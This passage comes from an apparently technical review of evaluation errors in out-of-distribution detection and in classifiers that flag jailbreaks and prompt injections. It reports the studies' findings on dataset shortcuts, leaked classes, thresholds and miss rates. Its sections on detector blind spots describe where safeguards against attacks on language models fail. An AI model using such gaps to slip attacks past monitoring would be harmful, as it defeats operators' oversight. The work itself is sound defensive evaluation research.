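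With one Vision Transformer, the best method on the older test sets was ViM, which combines features with raw outputs. On NINCO, the best was the Mahalanobis distance, and a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. This comparison is weaker evidence about contamination than the cleaning experiment, because NINCO also contains other kinds of outlier, some of which are very hard to detect even without contamination. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the same network accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels.

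Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, object that NINCO's images come from different sources than ImageNet-1K, so a detector might flag them for their style. They took images from the full ImageNet collection, which includes ImageNet-1K, so differences in style are small but overlaps in content are likely. They removed every class above or below a known class in ImageNet's hierarchy ("frozen dessert" contains "ice cream"). They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy sorts those inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours picking classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, and 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

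On these images, newer detectors improved very little on the baseline. They also reacted more strongly to changes of style than to new classes. For instance, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it made two of the detectors score the image as much further out of distribution.

On NINCO, by contrast, the Mahalanobis distance lowered one pretrained Vision Transformer's average FPR95 from 51.9% to 27.5%. Differences in style may explain part of this gain, but the choice of network also matters a great deal. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis distance raised FPR95 on NINCO from 72.4% to 85.9%. ImageNet-OOD also has no animals, so it can't measure how well a detector tells fur seals from sea lions. A developer who needs near-OOD results for animals would still have to use NINCO or a similar test set.

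### A trained class in the data that define "normal"

A developer can also label an entire trained class "OOD". *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in a collection of scanned documents. The detector runs a document classifier on each document once normally and 25 times with some of the classifier's internal components switched off. It uses 77 numbers to summarize how the classifier's representation of the document changes, and flags documents whose numbers lie far from those of the training documents. When memos, a class the classifier had been trained on, were treated as the outliers, the detector's AUROC was only 32.6%.

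The classifier had trained on memos, and memos were also in the fit set, the data from which the detector learns what is normal. The detector therefore correctly scored them as normal. When Balachandran replaced the memos with advertisements, which the classifier had not trained on, AUROC rose to 93.6% with the same classifier and fit set. Balachandran also deleted the memos and retrained the classifier five times with different random seeds. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent, including results for two standard detectors that use the classifier's features directly.

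| Method | Memos in training and fit set | Memos deleted, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Detector based on 77 numbers | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 63.4 | 92.4 |
| Linear classifier trained to recognize memos | 100.0 | 98.5 |

Balachandran retrained 35 models, 20 on documents with one of four classes deleted and 15 on newsgroup posts. The below-chance scores did not recur, whichever document class was deleted.

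A leaked class can have an AUROC far below 50%, even though the detector was trained on it just like the other classes, if it lies near the middle of the training data. Suppose a detector represents letters as 1, memos as 2 and forms as 3, and scores each document by its distance from the average, 2. Memos score 0, and letters and forms score 1. If memos are the supposed outliers, every in-distribution document scores higher than every memo, so AUROC is 0%. If letters are the supposed outliers, they score higher than the memos and tie with the forms, so AUROC is 75%, and the same is true for forms.

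The three values average exactly 50%. The average over all leaked classes must be 50% if the classes are of equal size and the detector stays the same, because for any two classes, the chance that a random member of the first outscores a random member of the second and the chance of the reverse add up to 100%. Balachandran leaked five of CIFAR-10's ten classes in turn with a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 47.9%, ranging from 25.1% for automobiles to 72.9% for cats. So this leak doesn't always push the AUROC below chance, and a class at the edge of the training data can even seem moderately detectable.

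### Balachandran's test for the leak

A low AUROC alone doesn't prove a leak, since the density model described earlier also scored far below chance on house numbers. Balachandran therefore requires two conditions. A linear classifier trained with labels must separate the supposed outliers from the in-distribution data with an AUROC of at least 95%. The better of two unsupervised detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples, must stay below 65%. The reasoning is that a network trained on a class has learned features that distinguish it, so a classifier with labels can separate it easily, while a detector fitted to that class treats it as in-distribution. A class that is new to the network and hard to detect should also be harder for the linear classifier to separate.

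To validate the test, Balachandran used four networks, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and created three kinds of setting:

- In 20 settings, trained classes served as outliers while their examples stayed in the fit set. The test caught 18, and missed cats with both CIFAR-10 networks.
- In 20 matched settings, the network and the outliers were the same, but the fit set no longer contained those classes. The test correctly passed all 20.
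- In 12 settings, the outliers came from other datasets. The test passed 11, and wrongly reported a leak for CIFAR-10 images with the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

The result is less impressive than it looks from the counts of 18 of 20 and 31 of 32. All 52 settings use the same four networks, so they are far from independent, as Balachandran acknowledges. The first condition also made no difference here, because the 65% cutoff alone would have given the same 52 verdicts. In a later check on text, it did prevent one false alarm, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. In the matched settings, the network had still trained on the supposed outliers, which makes them easier to detect than a truly new class.

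The comparison within each matched pair is more convincing. Removing the class from the fit set raised the better unsupervised AUROC from between 25% and 78% to between 81% and 100%. Even for cats with the ResNet-50, it rose from 77.5% to 99.2%. This comparison needs no retraining, but it requires knowing which training class to remove, and anyone who knows that could find the leak by reading the list of classes.

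Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard pairings of these networks with outlier datasets. The test indicated a leak in one, again CIFAR-10 images with the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50. Balachandran attributes this result to the difficulty of telling the two datasets apart, since the broad CIFAR-10 classes resemble many of the narrower ones in CIFAR-100. But Balachandran fitted every detector correctly, using only in-distribution training data, so there was no leak of this kind to find. The audit therefore measures how often the test gives false positives on standard data, not how often researchers make the mistake.

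The only real leak in the paper comes from a split that Balachandran had used in an earlier audit. The original work on that type of detector had kept its outlier class out of training. The form of the test that Balachandran recommends, which uses the network's ordinary features, detected this leak with only two of the five seeds. The test was far more decisive with the 77 numbers, but it then also reported leaks in three of five matched settings that had none. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. It gives good evidence that this mistake can ruin a score, but only preliminary evidence for the test.

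The test also doesn't detect known classes when the images come from another dataset. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, yet it passed Balachandran's test with both CIFAR-10 networks, because the unsupervised detectors had AUROCs of 77% and 80%. By Yang and colleagues' standard, the detectors should have accepted most of the STL-10 images.

### Inverted scores without a leak

Scores can also fall below chance when the supposed outliers really are missing from the fit set. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied a common design that holds out one class of a dataset as the outliers and fits a detector to the rest, without labels. They propose an index of how much the classes overlap. For each image, it takes the k most similar images and computes the share that belong to another class:

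ℓ_k(i) = (1/k) · (number of the k nearest neighbours of image i with a different class)

The index is the average of ℓ_k over all images. It is called "neighborhood class leakage", although it measures similarity between classes and involves no leak of data. The table compares it with the share of held-out classes that had an AUROC below 50%, averaged over three detectors. The detectors used either raw pixels or the codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images.

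| Dataset | Representation | Overlap index | Classes with AUROC below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% |

About half of the scores for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are inverted, which is roughly what the averaging argument predicts. If the classes overlap heavily, removing one of ten hardly changes what the detector learns, so the scores are much the same as if it had stayed in. Reversing the score doesn't help, because it would worsen the results for the other half of the classes, and nobody knows in advance which kind of outlier will arrive. The index doesn't fully explain the share of inverted scores, though, since the two rows for Fashion-MNIST have almost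 the same overlap but very different shares.

Balachandran computed this index for the 52 settings and found that it separated leaked settings from clean ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 52%. The comparison is unfair to the index because the settings in each matched pair differ only in their fit set, which the index doesn't use. The result does confirm that the two problems are distinct. A trained network can place memos in a tight cluster that hardly overlaps with other documents, and the detector will still accept them if that cluster is in its fit set.

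A low score therefore doesn't prove that a test is clean, and neither does a believable one, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier example, where the detector was trained on house numbers, the measured miss rate was 5% and the true one 27.5%. Suppose a fifth of the test photographs also show a parked car, a class that CIFAR-10 classifiers are trained on, and the detector accepts 95% of those photographs. The measured miss rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%, which is fairly close to the true rate only by luck. Inspecting 400 random test images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, would reveal the cars and estimate their share to within about four percentage points.

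## Training and test data drawn from the same datasets

Developers of text classifiers often pool several datasets, shuffle the examples and hold some back for testing, so the training and test data come from the same sources. The test score then measures performance on new examples from the datasets used for training, whereas a deployed classifier mostly receives text from other sources.

Suppose a developer wants to detect malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model do something its operator forbids. They collect 1,000 attacks from a public contest, where every prompt follows the same introductory text, and 1,000 ordinary office emails, then randomly split the combined data into training and test sets. Each dataset contains only attacks or only ordinary emails, so a classifier can label every test example correctly by checking for the introductory text, without learning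 what an attack is. In use, it would miss an attack inside an email and flag a harmless question that followed the introductory text.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found this kind of shortcut in chest X-rays. Developers had combined images of COVID-19 patients from publications and websites with images of other patients from a single American hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The networks relied partly on the left and right markers, which differed in style between the two sources. Swapping the markers between images shifted the predictions.

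### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much drawing training and test data from the same datasets inflates the scores of malicious-prompt classifiers. The study pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as emails) and attempts to extract secrets. For testing, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless ones and six with both.

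The classifiers are linear probes. A language model reads the prompt, and the probe takes the model's activations h, a list of internal numbers, at the end of the user's message. It then computes

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

Fomin compared two ways of testing these probes. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all prompts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this for each part. Leave-one-dataset-out trains on every dataset but one and tests on the one left out. For K datasets D₁, …, D_K, with 𝒟 for the whole collection, the result for dataset i is

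LODO_i = Metric(f_{𝒟∖D_i}, D_i)

where f_{𝒟∖D_i} is the classifier trained without D_i. The held-out dataset is out-of-distribution relative to the other K − 1, and the task stays the same, so this is a test of OOD generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same rotation over domains to choose settings, but here it produces the reported score.

| Language model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
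|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Rounding explains the small discrepancies in the last column, except in the bottom row, where the two AUROCs differ by 16.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when whole datasets are left out, which is 22 times as often.

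Some of this increase may come from how the AUROC is calculated. When whole datasets are left out, the AUROC pools scores from 17 probes, so it compares an email scored by one probe with an attack scored by another. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own inputs well. The five probes in cross-validation are trained on nearly the same data, so this hardly affects them.

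Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids pooling them, but the result depends on a fixed threshold, here 0.5. Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, same dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, overridden instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
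| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The gaps range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Results also vary by language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the output of software tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

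Fomin works for the security company Zenity and presented the study at a workshop, where review is usually lighter than at a main conference. Zenity's commercial interest matters more for the paper's comparisons with other companies' detectors than for the gap, which makes Fomin's own probes look worse.

### Searching for shortcuts in the coefficients

To find out whether the probes rely on shortcuts, Fomin trained a second kind of probe on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each one stands for a single recognisable concept. If w_j is the coefficient of feature j with all datasets in training, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient without dataset i, the feature's retention is

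r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0, and leaving out each of three datasets in turn changes it to 1.9, 2.2 and 0.3. The ratios to the original coefficient are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.15, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. The feature matters to the probe almost entirely because of the third dataset. Fomin calls a feature a "dataset shortcut" if its retention is below 0.5.

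By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were shortcuts for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut in the ordinary sense. Suppose one feature responds to instructions planted in tool output, and only one dataset contains such attacks. If the probe is trained without that dataset, the feature's coefficient might fall from 1.5 to 0.1, a retention of 0.07, even though the feature detects a real kind of attack. Low retention shows that the evidence for a feature comes from one dataset, but not whether that evidence concerns the attacks or the formatting.

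Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations. Fomin compares the first figure with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets, but always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Either way, the datasets are easy to tell apart, so probes could use dataset identity. This doesn't show that they do, since emails can also be told from trivia questions by their subject matter.

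Removing the 14 supposed shortcuts from the Llama probe only lowered its average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, which is a weaker position than the paper's title suggests.

### Why the usual remedies failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, which changed the aggregate leave-one-dataset-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Giving small datasets more weight and balancing the categories of attack both made the results slightly worse. Adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for features that reveal the dataset, gained 0.4 points but was unstable. Deleting the Gemma probe's 22 shortcut features produced the largest gain.

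The most direct remedy gave the worst result. Before training the probe, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets evidently also carry information about attacks.

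This is hard to avoid when datasets contain only one class. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if all positive images come from one source and all negative images from another, a method that hides the source from the network must also hide the diagnosis. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have this problem to some extent, because each contains prompts with only one label. Developers can do more about it during data collection, by gathering harmless and malicious examples in the same format and from the same place.

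### How much of the gap is real novelty

Leaving a dataset out of training removes its formatting, but it may also remove the only examples of its kind of attack. A classifier could then fail on that dataset because the attack is new to it, even if it never used a shortcut.

Fomin's leave-one-category-out test removes all datasets of one category. If leaving out a single dataset mainly deprives the probe of formatting cues, leaving out related datasets as well should lower performance further, because the probe also loses examples of similar attacks. Overall AUROC fell by another 2.8 points, but the drop was very uneven. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

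| Category | One dataset left out (%) | Whole category left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

For harmful requests, training on each dataset clearly helped with the other, and novelty matters a lot. The next two rows, for jailbreaks and injections, could mean either that novelty hardly matters or that the datasets in each category have little in common. The injection category, for example, combines instructions planted in tool output, documents and emails. If these are effectively different attacks, leaving out one dataset already makes its attack new, and removing the others adds little. The 8.4 points lost by leaving out datasets may therefore reflect novelty as well as shortcuts, and the further 2.8 points lost by leaving out categories may understate the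 effect of novelty.

When a dataset contains both harmless and malicious prompts, recognising it doesn't reveal a prompt's label. If recognising datasets explained the whole gap, the gap should nearly vanish on these mixed datasets. But Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on five of them, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. That average excludes BIPIA, a set of instructions planted in documents that is 95% malicious. With BIPIA included, the gap is 41.1 points.

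This rules out the simplest explanation, but it doesn't separate formatting from content. Attacks and harmless prompts within one dataset can also differ in style, and a probe can learn that difference only if the dataset is in training. What counts as malicious may also differ between datasets. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) dropped several BIPIA categories because their tasks, such as recommending a book, are harmless and a detector is arguably right to accept them. If Fomin's sample includes those categories, some of the probe's errors on BIPIA are disagreements over labels. Fomin's study doesn't check for this. DeGrave and colleagues checked for a similar problem by counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and performance still dropped.

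### Changing the format or the attack alone

Experiments that change only the training data or only the test data are more informative. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmless and one malicious dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair but missed most attacks from other datasets. In the worst case, a Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and only 1.2% of those in AdvBench. It plausibly missed the AdvBench requests because it had learned to associate questions with harm, and those requests are commands, like many of the harmless prompts in training.

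Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content, while keeping the grammar and length. The probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these prompts, but accepted 83% to 100% after the prompts were paraphrased. Phrasing clearly had a large influence on the probes. However, a probe that accepts anything unlike its malicious training set would also do well on the paraphrases. Shortcuts are also easier to learn from a single pair of datasets than from Fomin's 17.

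In *A False Sense of Security?*, an older study of industrial intrusion detection, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) did the reverse, changing the attack while keeping the source the same. They used network traffic from one gas-pipeline control system, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three kinds of classifier without one category, then measured how many of that category's attack packets each detected. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, detection of attacks on the system's settings fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. The equipment and data format were unchanged, so an unfamiliar type of attack alone can make a classifier fail almost completely.

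The same random forest, however, detected every packet in a category that misuses function codes, the numbers that specify what a device should do, even without training on that category. Another category in training also used codes that never occur in normal operation, so the classifier could learn that unusual codes are suspicious. Kus and colleagues concluded that human categories are a poor guide to which attacks a classifier treats as similar, which is another reason to be cautious about Fomin's comparison of categories.

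The effect of format is easier to isolate in images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors of AI-generated images that were trained on one generator's output and tested on the output of others. In the GenImage benchmark, the real photographs were compressed JPEG files of many sizes, while the generated pictures were uncompressed and came in a few fixed sizes. One detector recognised 80.5% of uncompressed real photographs as real, but 94.8% after light compression and 100% after strong compression. Removing these differences in compression and size from the training data raised average accuracy across generators by more than 11 percentage points for two types of network. The test generators had not changed, so format must have caused a good part of the original errors.

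Leaving out a dataset can't expose a shortcut that all the datasets share. In GenImage, the real photographs are compressed and the generated pictures are not, whichever generator one leaves out. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets, so some of the performance on new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. If attacks were shorter than harmless prompts in all of Fomin's datasets, a probe could pass every leave-one-dataset-out test by measuring length. These tests usually predict performance in deployment better than cross-validation does, but that performance can still be lower than they predict.

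These studies make it likely that shortcuts and novelty both contribute to Fomin's gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. One way to find out would be to hold out types of attack within each dataset and compare the drop in performance with the drop from holding out whole datasets. According to Fomin, TaskTracker, an earlier probe, was tested on held-out types of attack but not on held-out datasets. The relative contributions matter more for fixing a classifier than for forecasting its performance, because a developer about to deploy on a new source of text faces both problems at once. A uniform format can help only with shortcuts, while new kinds of attack require new examples.

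### Carrying a threshold to new data

A deployed classifier also needs a threshold, and a threshold that suits the training datasets may not suit a new dataset. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the held-out dataset. Some of the accuracy lost at the fixed threshold of 0.5 is therefore due to a poor choice of threshold, as with OD-test.

Biswas tested this directly in June 2026 with three published detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt-Guard-2. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the Deepset collection, then kept it fixed for other data. Because he had no control over what the detectors had trained on, the shift is relative to the Deepset data used to set the threshold, not necessarily to the training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed.

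| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset, which also set the threshold | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.7 |
| Harmful content planted in documents | 65.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69.3 | 69.3 | 96.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.3 |

The detectors missed more than half of the attacks even in the collection used to set the threshold. They did much better on jailbreaks, which probably resemble their training data. The threshold was intended to limit false alarms to 1%, but ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The threshold was also based on little data, since 1% of Deepset's 399 harmless prompts is about four prompts.

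Biswas's main finding is that the detectors are almost certain that the attacks they miss are harmless. He measures this certainty as the average of 1 − p over missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. But a missed attack is one that scores below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so the average had to exceed 0.972, 0.996 and 0.979 whatever the test data. The low thresholds are more informative than this average. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave more than half of the Deepset attacks a probability below 0.4%, so an application that reads its scores as probabilities would treat those attacks as safe.

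Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For harmful content planted in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Biswas rightly warns that the low overall error hides missed attacks, because the test had 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks. However, the error over the attacks alone is just the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability the detector gave that an input was an attack, so it doesn't test calibration in the usual sense. A detector that gave every input a 7.2% probability of being an attack, which is the actual share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated but have an error of 0.928 on the attacks. Miss rates and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold describe the problem more clearly.

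Other evaluations have begun to separate training and test datasets. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three pooled sources and tests on three fixed sets from other datasets, one of which includes harmless prompts with suspicious wording. *Gate AI* (2026) applies a single threshold to 16 public benchmarks and uses leave-one-dataset-out testing as a diagnostic, but its main score still comes from a random split of individual prompts. A second split keeps near-duplicates on the same side, though prompts from one benchmark can still appear in both training and test. To estimate error rates on a new source, developers would have to exclude the held-out dataset from both training and threshold selection, then report misses and false alarms on it.

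## What is still unseen by a model pretrained on the web

Developers can be sure that a model hasn't seen a held-out dataset only if they control all of its training data. Fomin kept each held-out dataset out of the probe's training data, but the underlying language model had already learned from a large part of the public web, which may include the same datasets. Many image detectors also start from a pretrained model. A test outlier can therefore be out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data but in-distribution relative to the pretraining data.

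In the vision experiments below, copies of test images account for only a small part of a model's score. It is much harder to tell how much the score depends on other pictures of the same things.

### Copies, near-copies, concepts and names

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, which has no automobile class, and uses the automobiles in CIFAR-10 as outliers. Automobiles may have entered the network's training data in several ways.

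| Overlap | Example | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The pretraining data contains the same photograph | Comparing the test images with the pretraining data |
| Near-copy | The pretraining data contains a cropped version, or another shot of the same car | The same comparison with a looser threshold, which still misses some cases |
| Same concept | The pretraining data contains photographs of other automobiles | Finding every picture of an automobile and pretraining again |
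| Name | The developer gives the model the word "automobile" as a label for outliers | Withholding the word |

None of these makes the test labels wrong, unlike the zebras and plates in ImageNet test sets. An automobile is a valid outlier for a CIFAR-100 classifier, however many automobiles were in the pretraining data. But if the network recognises the automobile because it learned to do so in pretraining, a good score may not carry over to objects that were absent from that data.

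### Near-OOD detection with pretrained networks

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned several pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10. The best earlier method had an AUROC of about 85% on this near-OOD task. Their best network reached 96% using the Mahalanobis distance.

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a network that its developers had already pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose roughly 21,000 classes include cars, trucks, ships and many breeds of dog. Hendrycks and colleagues had used most of the same collection, under the name ImageNet-22K, as auxiliary outliers, which a network learns to be uncertain about. Pretraining instead teaches the network to name these objects, but in both cases it learns from them before the test.

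Pretraining gives the network features that CIFAR-100 alone might not provide. A small network trained only on CIFAR-100 placed automobiles among the sunflowers and turtles in its feature space. A pretrained network separated the three classes even before fine-tuning, but its outlier scores became useful only afterwards.

But exposure to the outlier classes doesn't explain all of the result. The table lists results for five networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

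| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC with CIFAR-10 as outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller ResNet | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.6 | 90.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Vision Transformer combined with a ResNet | 91.7 | 96.2 |

The larger BiT network and the combined network classified CIFAR-100 about equally well, but their AUROCs differed by six points. The smaller BiT network did worse than the earlier method, whose AUROC was 85%. So a network can be pretrained on thousands of images of cars and still fail to flag many cars as outliers.

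Separating the effect of exposure from that of better general features would require removing the outlier classes from ImageNet-21k and pretraining again. Fort and colleagues did not do this, but their experiment on bacterial DNA comes closer. The in-distribution data were sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The validation outliers came from 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers from 60 others discovered later. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on the training data and the unlabelled validation data to fill in masked letters of the sequences, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known classes.

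With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC rose from 64.8% for an older type of network to 77.5% for the pretrained model, although the pretraining data contained none of the test classes. Some of the gain may come from the new architecture, and pretraining included validation outliers, which are a form of auxiliary data. Still, the split by year is much closer to deployment than a test on CIFAR-10, because a laboratory cannot pretrain on bacteria that nobody has discovered. Unknown classes can also make up 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample, so the concern is realistic.

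### Giving the model the outliers' names

CLIP learns from captioned web images to match pictures with text, so it can classify a picture without fine-tuning by comparing it with a list of candidate labels (zero-shot classification). When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, it detected CIFAR-10 images as outliers with an AUROC of 69.5%. CLIP had surely seen many captioned photographs of cats and trucks, so this low figure is further evidence that familiarity with a concept isn't enough for a model to detect it as an outlier.

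They then added the ten CIFAR-10 class names as labels for outliers. CLIP divides its probability among all 110 names, and the score for being in-distribution is the sum over the CIFAR-100 names:

p(in | x) = Σ_{c in CIFAR-100 names} p(c | x)

AUROC rose to 94.7%, and it was the same with the roles of the two datasets reversed. The two results must match because the two sums add up to 1, so reversing the roles only reverses the ranking. With both lists of names, CLIP is sorting pictures into two groups, neither of which is unknown to it in any useful sense.

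The single word "number" raised AUROC for detecting house numbers from 93.1% to 99.7%, with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data. Fort and colleagues suggest this method for developers who can name the likely outliers but have no pictures of them. This is sensible, since a sorting plant may well know that batteries sometimes arrive with the paper. But the benchmark result assumes a complete list of the outlier classes, so a plant that has listed only batteries should not expect the same performance on fireworks.

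Pictures of the outlier classes help even more. With one CIFAR-10 image per class, ten in total, the best pretrained network's AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7%. These images come from the same dataset as the test outliers, so this is outlier leakage, and pretraining makes even a very small leak effective.

### How much copies of test images add

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) audited seven widely used image collections for copies. It used CLIP to convert each image to a feature vector and compared images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It counted a similarity of at least 0.98 as an exact copy and one between 0.95 and 0.98 as a near-copy.

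Ramos and colleagues searched for benchmark images in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found copies or near-copies of 4.6% of the test images in ImageNet, 10.7% of those in OpenImages and 1.8% of those in Flickr30k. These are minimum figures, because when they tested their 0.95 threshold for a match on images they had deliberately flipped, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered, they found only 16% of the copies.

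An open version of CLIP trained on LAION classified 67.7% of the 2,281 copied ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 53.5% of the others. Yet the copies barely change the overall score. If a share p of the test images has leaked, and the model's accuracy is m on the leaked images and a on the rest, the leak inflates the total by

(1 − p) · a + p · m − a = p · (m − a)

Here that is 0.046 × 14.1, or about 0.6 percentage points.

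Even this figure may be too high, because Ramos and colleagues did not retrain the model without the copies, and images that people often repost may be easier to recognise anyway. Accuracy on the 271 exact copies was only 60.2%, which also suggests the figure is too high, since memorisation should help at least as much with an exact copy as with a near-copy.

Copies of test images in the training data can also lower a model's score. ImageNet's training set contains exact copies of 789 validation images, and 778 of them have a different label in training. A ResNet-50 trained on this set classified 29% of the 778 correctly, compared with 80% of all validation images. Ramos and colleagues attribute the gap to the model memorising the training labels. But some of these pictures probably show two objects and would be hard to label correctly anyway.

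In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to measure how the effect of leakage grows with the amount of leaked data. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for program code, to detect security flaws on three datasets, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are flawed with the share of flawed functions that the model flags. F1 rose almost linearly with the leaked share, and 20% leakage added 0.08 to 0.11.

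The formula above gives a straight line if the model learns the leaked examples individually and gets no better at the rest. F1 isn't a simple average, so the formula applies only roughly. Still, a gain of 0.08 to 0.11 at 20% leakage would mean the model scores about 0.4 to 0.55 higher on leaked examples than on the others. For the same leaked share, this is around three to four times the effect found for the LAION copies.

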